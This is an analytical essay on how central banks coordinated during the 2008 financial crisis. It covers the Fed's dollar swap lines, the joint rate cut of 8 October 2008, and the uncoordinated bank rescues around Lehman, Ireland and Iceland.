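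Some of the refused countries could ask another lender. Sheets wanted emerging economies in Europe to approach the ECB, which had already agreed to lend Hungary up to €5 billion against euro bonds. Hungary got euros from this arrangement, though, and a bank that owed dollars would still have to exchange them for dollars.

### Bank exposure and personal trust

Many economies needed dollars but only fourteen central banks got a line, so scholars have looked for reasons beyond the Fed's stated criteria. One proposed reason is that the Fed was protecting American banks. Sahasrabuddhe attributes versions of this argument to Joshua Aizenman and Gurnain Pasricha (2010) and Lawrence Broz (2015). If US banks have lent heavily in a country, a dollar shortage there can cause them losses, which gives the Fed a reason to prevent the shortage.

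The transcript offers some support for this. Dennis Lockhart of the Atlanta Fed noted that Citibank owned Banamex, one of Mexico's largest banks, and asked whether such a subsidiary could borrow dollars in Mexico and move them elsewhere. Sheets thought it probably could. But Spanish banks owned most of the other large Mexican banks and could already get dollars through the ECB. The staff's three criteria also did not include US banks' claims on a country, though these may have counted indirectly, since US banks tend to lend in large economies. This overlap makes it hard to tell from four cases whether the Fed was responding to a country's size or to what its borrowers owed US banks.

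Sahasrabuddhe accepts that exposure mattered but thinks it leaves too much unexplained. India also had an economy of more than $1 trillion and did at least as well as Brazil on many of the Fed's criteria, yet it received no line. She attributes the difference to personal trust. Although a swap is a promise between institutions, in an emergency a governor has to decide within hours whether to believe someone on the telephone, which is easier if the two have known each other for years.

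She interviewed 20 current and former central bankers between 2018 and 2020, including Bernanke, Trichet, Mervyn King of the Bank of England, Masaaki Shirakawa of the Bank of Japan and Duvvuri Subbarao of the Reserve Bank of India. She also worked in the archives of the Bank of England, the BIS and the New York Fed. Many of her examples are of ordinary contact before a formal decision. Paul Tucker of the Bank of England first discussed joint action with Kohn while they walked to a dinner in South Africa. Several governors stressed the private dinners in Basel. When she asked why some at the Fed had wanted to spare Mexico the stigma of the IMF, a former FOMC official replied, "that's what you get when you go to dinner parties."

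The countries that were refused a swap line had weaker ties. Iceland's governor, Davíð Oddsson, was a former prime minister whom several European governors distrusted. Subbarao came from India's finance ministry, and some interviewees thought his distance from Bernanke had hurt India's chances. Shirakawa knew and liked Subbarao, and India did get a dollar line from the Bank of Japan.

This is good evidence of how central bankers work, but weaker evidence of why some countries received a line and others didn't. Nearly all the interviewees came from countries inside the network, and potential interviewees in Mexico and Iceland declined or didn't reply, as Sahasrabuddhe acknowledges. Iceland's banks would have been a bad risk under any governor. Subbarao had been in office for less than two months. Fisher called Brazil "the dodgiest of the lot" but supported its line because of its weight in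 Latin America. The Fed also insisted on approving each drawing, which suggests that trust didn't settle the matter.

Trust between central bankers didn't guarantee a quick agreement either. Bernanke and Trichet were on good terms in September 2007, but the ECB still took almost three months to accept a swap line. Personal ties probably helped most once both sides wanted a deal. Shirakawa recalled that Japan's line was running within days and nothing leaked beforehand.

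### Whether the Fed had the legal power

The committee discussed at length which countries should have a line, but spent almost no time on whether the law allowed it to lend to them. *The Federal Reserve's Questionable Legal Basis for Foreign Central Bank Liquidity Swaps*, a law review note by Perry, argues that the law did not. No provision of the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 mentions swap lines. The Fed relies on section 14, which governs its open market purchases and sales, and on a reading that its lawyer Howard Hackley worked out in 1962.

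Hackley combined several provisions. The first paragraph of section 14 lets the regional Reserve Banks buy and sell "cable transfers" at home or abroad, including with foreign banks. In 1913 people bought foreign currency by cable transfer, so he took this as permission to deal in currencies. Section 14(e) lets a Reserve Bank open accounts in foreign countries "wheresoever it may be deemed best" for buying, selling and collecting bills of exchange, which are written orders to pay that merchants used to finance trade. Hackley read that purpose as limiting where the Fed may open an account but not how it may use one, so the Fed could hold foreign currency there, including currency it received in a swap.

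He admitted that the law gave no explicit authority. The Treasury's general counsel, Robert Knight, nevertheless advised against asking Congress for it, partly because members might use the bill to make other changes to the Fed.

Perry finds the reading strained even for the 1960s. In 1933 the Fed's board wrote that foreign accounts were only for handling bills of exchange and similar open market business. The following year, Congress gave the Treasury the job of intervening in currency markets, through a new Exchange Stabilization Fund. The reading fits the 2008 swap lines even less well. A private contract with one chosen central bank doesn't look much like a purchase in an open market, and some scholars think it is more like a loan from the discount window.

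The Fed's defenders point out that Congress has known about the lines since 1962 and has never forbidden them. In 1980 it even allowed the Fed to invest the foreign currency it held, which implies that the Fed could lawfully hold some. Perry replies that Congress's silence does not amount to consent and that the swaps of that period served a different purpose. A House subcommittee revisited the 1980 law in 1983, partly out of concern that the Fed might become a lender of last resort to foreign institutions. A Fed governor assured it that the Fed had used the new power only to invest currency from its exchange operations, but by 2008 the Fed was lending to foreign banking systems on a huge scale.

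Perry would prefer Congress to authorize the swap lines. Failing that, the Fed could run them under section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, its emergency lending power. That would give them a firmer legal basis, but since 2010 the Fed has needed the Treasury secretary's approval before it opens an emergency program. An elected administration could then veto who gets dollars, which would make the lines more accountable and quite possibly slower.

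Perry seems to be right about the legal text, but the Fed seems to be right about practice, since nobody stopped it in 2008. The weak legal basis made the lines easy to start because the Fed didn't have to wait for a vote in Congress, but it also means no statute clearly protects them if Congress or a president turns against them.

### From temporary to permanent lines

The program ended on 1 February 2010. Investors already doubted Greece's ability to pay its debts, and that spring the trouble reached the markets where banks borrow dollars. On Saturday 8 May, Trichet telephoned Bernanke and made what Bernanke called a personal appeal to reopen the lines. King and Shirakawa called on Sunday morning. The same day, the FOMC held a conference call and the Fed announced new lines with the ECB, the Bank of England, the Swiss National Bank and the Bank of Canada. The Bank of Japan joined soon afterwards.

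Sahasrabuddhe treats this weekend as some of her best evidence, and it does show governors using their friendships. The Fed restored the lines 97 days after the old program ended, but only about a day after Trichet's call. It could also act that quickly because much of the work was already done: the contracts existed, the committee knew the arguments, and the borrowers had repaid every dollar the last time.

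Sheets had warned the committee in November 2009 that this readiness might not last. In a future crisis, he said, going from no lines to four would be harder than going from four to fourteen. He also said that in ten years the people at the New York Fed who had done the work might have moved to other jobs.

On 31 October 2013 the Fed made permanent its five remaining swap lines, with the central banks of the euro area, the UK, Switzerland, Japan and Canada. The other five banks also made their lines with one another permanent, so that each of the six could obtain any of the others' currencies. The Fed said this would remove market uncertainty about whether it would renew the lines. It kept some discretion over drawings. The Foreign Currency Subcommittee would consult the full committee before the first drawing "if possible", and could leave later, routine drawings to the official who manages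 the Fed's market operations, in consultation with the chairman.

No emerging economy was among the five. The legal scholar Katharina Pistor, whom Perry cites, called the choice of members an inherently political act. The countries most likely to run short of dollars still had to build up their own reserves or borrow from the IMF.

### March 2020

The Covid-19 pandemic was the first global test of the permanent lines. On 15 March 2020, four days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, the Fed and its five partners cut the interest rate on dollar loans from 50 to 25 basis points above the expected overnight rate and added 84-day loans to the existing one-week loans. On 19 March the Fed opened temporary lines with nine more central banks, and the next day the five permanent partners said they would offer one-week loans daily instead of weekly. The amount outstanding peaked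 at about $449 billion in late May, compared with a little over $580 billion in December 2008.

| Central banks | Limit at the end of October 2008 | Crisis lines after October 2013 | March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro area, UK, Switzerland, Japan | None | Permanent | Permanent line, at a lower price |
| Canada | $30 billion | Permanent | Permanent line, at a lower price |
| Australia, Sweden | $30 billion each | No line | $60 billion each |
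| Brazil, Mexico, South Korea, Singapore | $30 billion each | No line | $60 billion each |
| Denmark, Norway, New Zealand | $15 billion each | No line | $30 billion each |

The nine temporary recipients were the same nine central banks that had held a line in 2008 and had not received a permanent one. The Fed doubled each limit and added nobody new. Trust is a difficult explanation for this choice because, as Sahasrabuddhe notes, the leaders who had built the network had left office by then. She suggests that the permanent lines had made up for the missing friendships, but nine of the fourteen recipients had no permanent line. The Fed seems to have reused its 2008 list, whatever its original reasons for including each country.

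Making some swap lines permanent saved some time in 2020, though perhaps less than one would expect. The five permanent partners could borrow without a new agreement, and changing the price took a weekend. But the other nine waited only four days longer, and in May 2010 the Fed had revived expired lines in about a day. The Fed announced lines for the four emerging economies eight days after the pandemic was declared in 2020, compared with 44 days after Lehman's failure in 2008. Most of that gain can't be due to permanence, because their lines weren't permanent. A tested contract and a list of approved borrowers probably helped more. The pandemic was also much easier to recognize as an emergency than the first money-market troubles of August 2007, and nobody could blame the borrowers for it.

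On 31 March 2020 the Fed also adopted an idea it had turned down in 2008. It announced that foreign central banks would be able to borrow dollars against the Treasury bonds they kept at the New York Fed, much as Lacker and Rosengren had proposed. The facility opened on 6 April, and the Fed made it permanent in July 2021. A country without a swap line could raise dollars without selling its bonds if it owned enough of them and the Fed approved its access. The nine temporary swap lines expired at the end of 2021.

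### Political doubts in 2025 and 2026

The five permanent lines have no expiry date, but the Fed can still refuse a request to draw on them. In March 2025 Reuters reported that some European central bankers and supervisors had begun asking informally whether they could still count on the Fed for dollars under President Trump. Its sources thought a refusal highly unlikely. The following month Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chairman, said the Fed was still ready to supply dollars to other central banks because this also served American interests.

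In October 2025 the US Treasury agreed to a $20 billion swap with Argentina's central bank, using the Exchange Stabilization Fund. Shortly before Argentina's elections that month, Trump said the US would not be generous if President Javier Milei's party lost. By January 2026 Argentina had repaid what it drew. The Fed had no part in choosing the borrower, so the episode is weak evidence of how the Fed would treat the ECB. But it does show that an administration can put its own political conditions on dollars when the Treasury makes the decision.

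Europe would find it hard to replace the Fed as a source of dollars. At the peak in December 2008, the ECB owed the Fed more than $310 billion, according to Sheets and colleagues, or about one and a half times what the euro area's central banks held in reserves.

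## The joint interest rate cut of 8 October 2008

At 7 a.m. Washington time on 8 October 2008, six central banks announced interest rate cuts within seconds of each other. Bernanke had first raised the idea by telephone four days earlier. The cuts came 23 days after Lehman's failure and 426 days after money markets first seized up. *World's Central Banks Coordinate Cut in Rates* (Bradsher, Jolly and Andrews, 2008) reports that Fed officials said they had never before coordinated a rate cut with other central banks.

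Swap lines got dollars to banks that could not borrow them, while a rate cut affects the whole economy and works more slowly. It lowers the interest banks pay to borrow overnight, which should make loans cheaper for firms and households and lead them to spend more. The usual risk is higher inflation, and for most of 2008 central banks disagreed about how serious that risk was.

### Rates moving in opposite directions

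The Fed had cut its main rate to 2% by April 2008, but the ECB raised its own to 4.25% in July. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, raised its rate in February, July and September, ending at 4.75% (Currency Thoughts, *Swedish Riksbank Lops Another 50 Basis Points Off Its Repo Rate*, 2008). On 16 September, the day after Lehman failed, Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, was still warning the British government that inflation would rise.

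European policymakers still saw the crisis as mainly American, and in mid-September Trichet described the euro area's weakness as a temporary "trough". The Fed was in no hurry to cut rates either. At the 16 September meeting where it delegated control of the swap lines, the Fed's policy committee left the main rate at 2% and said that weak growth and inflation were both significant concerns.

Then governments had to rescue one European bank after another. On 2 October the ECB's 21 policymakers discussed a rate cut for the first time since the credit squeeze began, Kennedy (2008) reported for Bloomberg. They did not cut rates, but Trichet told the press about the discussion, and investors began to bet on a quarter-point cut in November.

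### Four days of telephone calls

Lanman reconstructed the calls between Bernanke, Trichet and King for Bloomberg the day after the announcement, in *Bernanke's Push for Global Cut Began With Trichet, King Talks* (2008). Bernanke saw Trichet's remarks as a chance to push for a joint cut. He telephoned Trichet and King on Saturday 4 October and again on Sunday. The three kept talking on Monday, and each came to think a cut would help.

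At six on Tuesday morning, Washington time, Masaaki Shirakawa of the Bank of Japan and Mark Carney, governor of the Bank of Canada, joined them on a conference call. The governors worked on changes to a joint statement that the Fed had drafted. Lanman doesn't mention the Swiss or Swedish governors, whose banks also took part in the cut, so he probably leaves out other conversations.

That afternoon Bernanke hinted in a speech that rates might have to fall. The Dow Jones index of US shares closed down 5.1%, its fifth daily loss in a row. The FOMC met by videoconference at 5:30 p.m. After briefings on the markets and the economic forecast, Bernanke skipped the usual discussion of regional economies and turned to the proposal.

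The Star Tribune's *Bernanke's statements on Oct. 7, 2008 are really pretty remarkable* (2014) prints his argument from the transcript, part of which was an ordinary case for lower rates. Commodity prices had dropped, and bond prices implied that investors expected inflation of only about 1.35% a year over the next decade. Consumer spending had been falling even before the latest panic, and the staff now expected unemployment above 7% for a couple of years (it later reached 10%). Bernanke admitted he was surprised, because he had expected to keep the rate at 2% for a long time.

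Yet he said he might not have proposed a cut that day without the chance to act with five other central banks. He thought joint action would raise confidence, by showing that the central banks agreed about the danger, and would reduce the risk to the dollar. If the Fed alone cuts its rate, investors earn less on dollars than on euros, so they tend to sell dollars, and a falling dollar makes imports more expensive. If the ECB cuts by the same amount, the difference between the two rates does not change.

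Bernanke considered the ECB "the real key". It had been slow to accept that Europe would suffer badly, and he thought a coordinated move would give it a way out of the difficult position it had put itself in. Similarly, in December 2007 the ECB would accept a swap line only as part of a wider operation. In both cases, acting jointly seems to have helped the ECB take a step that would have been awkward alone.

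Robert Rasche, who represented the St. Louis Fed on the call, was among those who doubted that a cut was a good idea, but he had no vote. All ten voting members supported the cut.

### Separate decisions under separate laws

| Central bank | Before | After | Change in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | 2% | 1.5% | −50 |
| ECB | 4.25% | 3.75% | −50 |
| Bank of England | 5% | 4.5% | −50 |
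| Bank of Canada | 3% | 2.5% | −50 |
| Riksbank | 4.75% | 4.25% | −50 |
| Swiss National Bank (target range) | 2.25–3.25% | 2–3% | −25 |
| Bank of Japan | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0 |

Only five of the cuts that day were half a point, although some reports, including *Coordinated rate cuts unprecedented* (Henn, 2008), counted six. The exception was the Swiss National Bank, which aimed to keep a market rate, the three-month LIBOR for Swiss francs, within a range and lowered that range by a quarter of a point. However, LIBOR had risen to 3%, above the middle of the old range, and the bank's *Joint statement by central banks* (2008) promised to bring it down to 2.5%. By that measure, the Swiss were also easing by half a point.

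The Bank of Japan had little left to cut, and the joint text in the Federal Reserve's *FOMC statement* (2008) records only its "strong support". China's central bank lowered its one-year lending rate by 27 basis points the same day. The joint statement does not name the bank, and Lanman describes its cut as separate, although several news reports counted it among the participants.

Each central bank had to make its own interest rate decision under its own law, since the joint statement did not change any rates. Several made theirs after the governors had already worked on the text announcing the result.

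In the US, the cut took two decisions. The FOMC voted to lower the target for the overnight rate between banks. The Fed's board of governors separately approved a request from the directors of the Boston Fed to lower the discount rate, which applies to loans from the discount window.

The ECB's Governing Council decided on the cut by teleconference, according to the European Central Bank's *Monetary policy decisions* (2008). The ECB announced the cut four days after Bernanke's first call. Its rates for overnight loans and deposits changed immediately, but the cut in its main rate applied from the lending operation due to settle on 15 October, eleven days after the call.

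British law makes the Bank of England responsible for setting interest rates to meet an inflation target that the government chooses, and leaves the decision to the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee. The committee already had a meeting scheduled for 8 and 9 October, but it held a special one on the 8th, some hours earlier than planned (Bank of England, 2008). Financial Mirror's *BoE unanimous on Oct coordinated rate cut-minutes* reports that King described the international discussions to the other eight members and invited them to decide whether to join the cut, which they unanimously agreed to do.

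The Riksbank's chairman, Stefan Ingves, called a meeting of its six-member board the same day because several central banks were planning to act together, according to the *Separate minutes of the Executive Board meeting on 8 October 2008* (2008).

The FOMC had therefore voted the evening before the British and Swedish committees met. If either committee had refused to cut rates, the governors would have had to rewrite the joint statement within hours or delay it. Each governor relied on the others to judge how their own committees would vote, and in this case they judged correctly.

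This arrangement also let everyone describe the cut as a domestic decision. Sandra Pianalto of the Cleveland Fed, who voted for it, said in 2010 that the Fed does not coordinate policy with other central banks and acts on its own mandate, according to a collection of officials' remarks compiled by the research firm Wrightson. Her statement describes the law accurately, but it is less accurate about what happened on 7 October, since the FOMC's minutes show that members welcomed the chance to coordinate.

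The meeting schedule also helped. The Bank of England was due to announce a decision on 9 October, investors expected the Fed to cut by 29 October at the latest, and the ECB's next rate meeting was on 6 November. If each had waited until its next regular meeting to make the same cut, it would have come one day later in London, three weeks later in Washington and about four weeks later in Frankfurt.

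### What markets did

The announcement came after most Asian markets had closed. Japan's Nikkei index had lost 9.4% in its worst day in two decades, and Indonesia had shut its stock exchange after shares fell 10.4%. Hong Kong shares fell 8.2% even though the city's monetary authority had cut its own rate by one percentage point that morning.

European shares recovered some of their losses on the news and then fell again. The Swiss market rose 1.58% after the announcement but closed down 5.51% (Swissinfo, *Central bank joins interest rates cuts*). In New York, the Dow swung all day and closed 189 points lower at 9,258, a loss of about 2% (Aversa, 2008, *Banks around world cut interest rates as stocks plummet*).

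Currencies moved much less. The euro rose from $1.363 to $1.3705, or about half a percent, which fits Bernanke's argument that cutting together would protect the dollar from a sharp fall.

Share prices are only a rough measure of the cut's effect, though. Investors already expected lower US rates after Bernanke's speech, so only the timing and the coordination were new. The British government had announced its bank rescue that morning. The emergency cut may also have alarmed some investors by revealing how worried the central banks were.

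### A signal, or the wrong treatment

After the announcement, Trichet said it had been right to give "a very powerful signal of confidence and of intimate cooperation". Five weeks later, Bernanke (2008) also said in *Policy Coordination Among Central Banks* that the central banks had meant to signal their resolve to act together. The FOMC's minutes repeat Bernanke's argument on the call that a joint cut would help the economy more than the same cut by the Fed alone.

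Critics thought the central banks were addressing the wrong problem. The day before the cut, the IMF had warned that losses in the US financial sector could reach $1.4 trillion. A bank that may be insolvent can't easily borrow, however low the official rate is, because lenders fear they won't get their money back. It needs new capital from shareholders or the government.

A group of economists who shadow the Bank of England's rate decisions discussed the joint cut on 14 October. One member, Andrew Lilico, showed a chart of the gap between LIBOR and the Bank of England's rate, and agreed that the cut had had no effect in the UK (Institute of Economic Affairs, 2016). For example, if the official rate falls from 5% to 4.5% while banks go on charging each other 6.25%, the gap widens from 1.25 to 1.75 points, and a company whose loan follows LIBOR pays the same as before. The record of the meeting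 describes putting public capital into banks as necessary for rate cuts to have any effect again.

Six days is too short to judge a rate cut, which normally takes many months to affect spending. Bernanke also partly answered the critics by arguing that even when the gap is wide, a lower official rate can offset some of the cost of credit, because LIBOR might otherwise have risen further. But he agreed with their main point, saying that neither lending nor rate cuts would solve the crisis. Geithner had already said on the FOMC call that lending more to banks would not fix their lack of capital. Bernanke believed only government money could solve the crisis, perhaps along with new regulation, and he complained that European governments were acting erratically and without coordination. He recommended the cut as a "bridge" until their plans were ready.

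Later events fit this modest claim better than the idea that the cut sent a powerful signal. The LIBOR-OIS spread was higher two days after the cut than before it. According to the Federal Reserve's minutes, market pressures eased somewhat only in the following week, after the bank rescues and the removal of the swap line caps, so there is little reason to credit the rate cut.

The joint cut probably did more to change policy at the ECB, which lowered its rate by another half point on 6 November (Trichet and Papademos, 2008, *Introductory statement with Q&A*). The Riksbank and the Fed made further half-point cuts in October, and the Swiss National Bank made one in November. These central banks now all agreed that rates should fall, and each went back to choosing its own dates.

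### Secrecy

Outsiders could have guessed most of the plan. World leaders had called for joint action for days, and on 7 October Bloomberg's *Bernanke, Paulson, Trichet May Act to Unblock Lending* (2008) suggested that falling share prices might push Europe's governments and central banks to coordinate aid and lower rates. The participants concealed the date, the size of the cuts and who would take part.

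It is less clear how much the central bankers concealed from their own governments. Trichet was due in Paris on 4 October, the day of Bernanke's first calls, to meet the leaders of France, Germany, Italy and the UK (Thesing, 2008, *Trichet Says ECB Discussed Rate Cut as Growth Slowed*). Lanman does not say whether Trichet mentioned the idea of a joint cut to them. The secrecy was not complete in Sweden, where a representative of the council that parliament appoints to oversee the Riksbank attended the board's meeting.

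Keeping the group small reduced the risk of a leak. The central banks needed no government's consent to change their rates, so telling more people would not have given anyone more power to act. A leak on 7 October would have made it harder for the British and Swedish committees to vote against the cut, because doing so would have been a public break with the Fed and the ECB.

The drawback was that markets learned of the rate cut and the governments' measures separately. DW's *Coordinated Rate Cut* (2008) reported that Gordon Brown, the British prime minister, presented his bank rescue on the same day as the cut and proposed a Europe-wide funding plan, only days after EU leaders had rejected a common bailout fund. A combined announcement might have reassured investors more, but advance notice of the rate cut would not have settled governments' disagreement about who should pay for the banks.

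The central banks also gave the public a simpler explanation than the FOMC had heard. Their joint statement justified the cut by citing lower inflation and weaker growth, and didn't mention the banks' need for capital. Bernanke acknowledged in his November speech that monetary policy had not resolved the strains in financial markets. He had predicted this the evening before the cut, but the Fed did not release the transcript of his remarks until February 2014.

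## Bank rescues, where coordination was late or failed

Bernanke had recommended the joint rate cut as a stopgap until governments were ready to deal with the banks. By then governments had been acting separately for fourteen months, and some of their measures had made things worse for their neighbors. The G7 countries did not announce a common approach until 10 October 2008.

### Thirteen months without a common diagnosis

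*International Coordination of Economic Policies in the Global Financial Crisis* (Truman, 2019) blames much of the delay on the lack of a shared diagnosis. Until September 2008, most officials saw only a shortage of cash, which central banks could relieve, and missed the losses that somebody would have to absorb.

Mervyn King later recalled that in early September 2007 bank regulators told central bank governors meeting in Basel not to worry about US subprime mortgages, home loans to borrowers with weak credit. He said the regulators thought the market was too small to bring down a major bank. In June 2008 the BIS still called inflation a clear and present threat in its annual report and favored higher interest rates in most of the world.

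The usual statistics also misled officials. Before the crisis, they worried about countries that spent more abroad than they earned, and Europe looked harmless because its payments to and from the rest of the world nearly balanced. But European banks were borrowing and investing huge sums in dollars, which largely canceled out in the totals that officials watched. In 2007, about $2,056 billion flowed from Europe into the US, compared with $749 billion from Asia.

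Truman finds only two cases of coordinated policy in the 403 days between when the money markets first seized up and Lehman's failure: the swap lines and a study of the causes of the turmoil. The US proposed the study, and the G7 assigned it to the Financial Stability Forum on 19 October 2007. It covered banks' risk management, the accounting for derivatives, supervision and the credit rating agencies. It did not cover when a government should support a failing bank, or how several governments should close one that operated in all their countries.

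Truman writes with hindsight, and he admits that he too underestimated the danger in April 2007. He also allows that officials may have sounded calm in public to avoid starting a panic. By the summer of 2008, American officials were privately very worried, but a better diagnosis would not have been enough, because they lacked the legal power to close a large investment bank in an orderly way. When they asked Barney Frank, who chaired the responsible House committee, for that power, he told them it was politically impossible.

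### The Lehman weekend

In March 2008 the Fed lent $29 billion to help the US bank JPMorgan buy Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank. Lehman was running out of cash by the second week of September, and the New York Fed wanted private banks to pay this time. Its model was the 1998 rescue of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, when 14 firms met at the New York Fed's offices and put in $3.6 billion.

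*Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), an investigation for the bankruptcy court, quotes the New York Fed's draft plan of 10 September. Under the plan, officials would summon the heads of the big Wall Street firms at no more than two hours' notice and tell them that the government was willing to let Lehman fail. The New York Fed would decide how much it was prepared to lend but not disclose the figure. It planned to contact foreign supervisors on the Friday evening, while the bankers were meeting, but Geithner called Callum McCarthy, chairman of Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA), on Thursday 11 September.

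On Friday Henry Paulson, the US Treasury secretary, told the bankers that the government would not contribute a penny. The two possible buyers were Bank of America and the British bank Barclays. Bank of America dropped out on Saturday and agreed to buy another investment bank, Merrill Lynch.

Barclays' deal to buy Lehman failed over a guarantee of Lehman's trades. A merger takes weeks or months to complete, and Lehman's trading partners would have stopped dealing with it on Monday unless someone promised to honor its trades until then. JPMorgan had made that promise for Bear Stearns, whose partners kept trading with it until the merger closed in June. The New York Fed wanted the same from Barclays, but British rules required a shareholder vote first. Ball (2016) estimates in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* that the vote would have taken a month or two.

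By Sunday 14 September, the Wall Street firms had agreed to finance Lehman's worst assets. Valukas puts their commitment at $20 billion or more, while the New York Fed's general counsel, Baxter (2010), gives about $30 billion in *Too Big to Fail*. Channel 4 News' *Did US authorities try to palm off Lehman's to Britain?* reports that Geithner telephoned McCarthy at 1 p.m., presumably London time, to ask for a waiver of the shareholder vote. Christopher Cox, head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, asked again at 3 p.m., and McCarthy told him there was no precedent for a waiver in such circumstances.

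McCarthy wanted the New York Fed to give the guarantee instead. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008*, a chapter of the official American report on the crisis, records the FSA's objection that Barclays might have faced unlimited liabilities indefinitely, even if the purchase fell through. Paulson ruled out an American guarantee and appealed to Alistair Darling, Britain's finance minister, who refused. Two years later Darling agreed that he had vetoed the deal. He asked people to imagine that he had let a British bank buy a very large American one that collapsed the following week.

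In the American account, British authorities blocked a nearly finished rescue of Lehman at the last moment. Baxter testified that the New York Fed learned only on Sunday that Barclays could not deliver the guarantee covering all of Lehman's trades, and he told the commission that Barclays had always known it would need one. He believed that the British government did not want the deal. He also said the Fed could not legally provide the guarantee itself, because it may lend only against collateral and the guarantee would have had none.

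British officials say they gave plenty of warning. The FSA says Darling told Paulson on Friday that no deal was possible if it exposed Barclays to too much risk. Paulson, it says, accepted this and said the New York Fed might offer some help. On Saturday evening McCarthy told Geithner that any proposal would raise significant issues. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said he and John Varley, Barclays' chief executive, had agreed that day that the purchase needed American financial backing, according to Taipei Times (2009). Varley would not take the purchase to his board without it. If that is right, a waiver alone would not have saved the deal.

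The FSA's account calls for some caution, because the FSA gave it in writing more than a year later and refused to let Valukas interview the people who had made the decision. But Cox, who had pressed for the waiver, told Valukas that the FSA had never been unreasonable in dealing with him. Paulson's tactics may also have misled London. His refusal to spend public money was partly a bargaining position to make the Wall Street firms pay, and according to Cox most of the bankers probably saw it that way. The British could easily have thought an American guarantee was still possible.

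Ball thinks both governments had more time than they claimed. He argues that, at realistic prices, Lehman had about $570 billion in assets and about the same in debts, of which $115 billion would not fall due for at least a year. Even if every other creditor had demanded immediate repayment, Lehman would have needed $455 billion and could have offered $570 billion in collateral. He estimates that about $88 billion would have kept it open for weeks or months, perhaps long enough for Barclays's shareholders to vote. Bernanke has maintained that Lehman did not have enough collateral, but Ball found that Bernanke never gave the commission figures to support this. Ball's calculation depends on the value of assets that few people wanted to buy that weekend. As Truman points out, lenders were already pulling their money from several other large American and European firms, so saving Lehman would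 not have ended the crisis.

The authorities had also not agreed who would lend to Lehman's London subsidiary after a bankruptcy, and the Basel Committee had failed in the 1970s to settle who should lend to a bank that operates in several countries. The New York Fed lent tens of billions of dollars to Lehman's American brokerage, which stayed open for several days. Baxter hadn't known that the London firm depended on cash from its American parent, and he assumed that the Bank of England could support it. The FSA asked whether the New York Fed's loans would extend to London and was told they would not, so the London firm went into administration, the British form of insolvency, and its clients could not get at their positions.

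On Tuesday 16 September, the FSA approved Barclays's purchase of much of Lehman's American business, according to CNNMoney's *Aftermath* (2008). British regulators were evidently willing to let Barclays buy parts of Lehman once it did not have to guarantee the whole firm.

### Ireland and Iceland

European officials, who had earlier criticized the US for rescuing banks, criticized it for letting Lehman Brothers fail. Christine Lagarde, then France's finance minister, called the decision horrendous. Over the next three weeks, governments across Europe and in the US extended deposit insurance, guaranteed bank debts and nationalized banks, mostly without consulting each other.

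Ireland's guarantee of 30 September is the best-known example. Anglo Irish Bank, a big property lender, was about to run out of cash. On the evening of 29 September, the prime minister, Brian Cowen, and the finance minister, Brian Lenihan, met the heads of the country's two largest banks. Richard Burrows of Bank of Ireland later testified that the two banks offered €10 billion to keep Anglo going before anyone mentioned a guarantee, TheJournal.ie reported. Cowen testified that Lenihan at first wanted to nationalize Anglo and guarantee the other banks, but changed his mind (TheJournal.ie, 2015). In the early hours, Cowen and Lenihan decided to ask the cabinet for a blanket guarantee. It covered the deposits and most of the debts of six lenders for two years, a total of about €400 billion, or roughly twice Ireland's annual economic output.

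Officials had considered a guarantee, among other options, as early as January 2008, according to The Irish Times' *Banking inquiry*, a summary of the Irish parliament's investigation. But nobody had ordered an independent, in-depth examination of the banks. The central bank and the regulator assured ministers that all six lenders were solvent, although The Irish Times' *Banking Inquiry report* says that the word "solvent" was removed from the final announcement.

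Ireland had also done some planning for a crisis. In July 2007 it set up a standing group of the central bank, the regulator and the finance ministry, as the EU required of every member state, according to the Oireachtas Banking Inquiry's *Preparation for the Crisis*. But these groups were national, and other European governments learned of the bank guarantee only after Ireland had decided on it.

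A guarantee in one country can draw deposits out of banks in another. If a British bank failed, a saver with £100,000 in it was certain of getting back only £35,000. The Irish state now promised to repay the full amount at Irish banks, including their branches in Britain. British banks soon complained that customers were moving their savings, although it is hard to say how much moved because of the guarantee, since some savers already distrusted weak British lenders. On 3 October the UK announced that it would raise its limit to £50,000. On 5 October Germany promised to protect all private savings, and Denmark agreed on a blanket guarantee of its own. Germany was responding to the near-collapse of a large German property lender that weekend as well as to Ireland.

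The same thing had just happened inside the US. When the Treasury offered to insure money market funds, which many Americans use much like bank accounts, people began moving money out of banks to get the protection. Bernanke told the Federal Open Market Committee on 29 September that the Treasury had therefore limited the insurance to money in the funds before a set date. The US government could correct its own mistake within days, but no European authority could impose a similar limit on Ireland.

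Iceland's government could not have guaranteed its banks' foreign debts, which were many times the size of the country's economy. One bank, Landsbanki, had attracted about 300,000 British savers with an online account called Icesave. Because Icesave was a branch of Landsbanki and not a separate British company, Icelandic authorities were mainly responsible for supervising it and insuring its deposits. On 6 October Iceland's parliament gave the regulator emergency powers, and the regulator took over Landsbanki the next day. It then moved domestic deposits into a new state-owned bank and left the foreign branches with the old bank.

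Darling spoke by phone to Iceland's finance minister, Árni Mathiesen, on 7 October and concluded that Iceland did not intend to repay British savers. On 8 October the British Treasury froze Landsbanki's UK assets under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, which also covers threats to the British economy. Britain repaid the savers itself and pursued Iceland for the money. The legal dispute lasted until January 2013, when the EFTA Court ruled that Iceland had not broken European deposit insurance rules.

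The freeze protected British claims, but using an anti-terrorism law against an ally made it even harder for Iceland's remaining banks to find anyone who would deal with them.

### The common plan of October

Britain also announced its bank rescue on 8 October. It offered up to £50 billion of new capital for the largest banks and guarantees for £250 billion of new bank debt, and it expanded its cash lending program for banks to £200 billion. Capital covers losses because the government buys shares in the bank, which does not have to repay the money by a fixed date. The debt guarantee lets a bank borrow for longer than a few days because the state will repay the lender if the bank fails. The cash loans keep the bank open in the meantime.

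The US passed its rescue law on 3 October, four days after the House first rejected it. The law provided $700 billion, and the administration had presented it mainly as a way to buy bad mortgage assets from banks. On 4 October, European leaders failed to agree on a common approach. Continental governments disliked bailouts and tended to favor lending to banks rather than providing capital.

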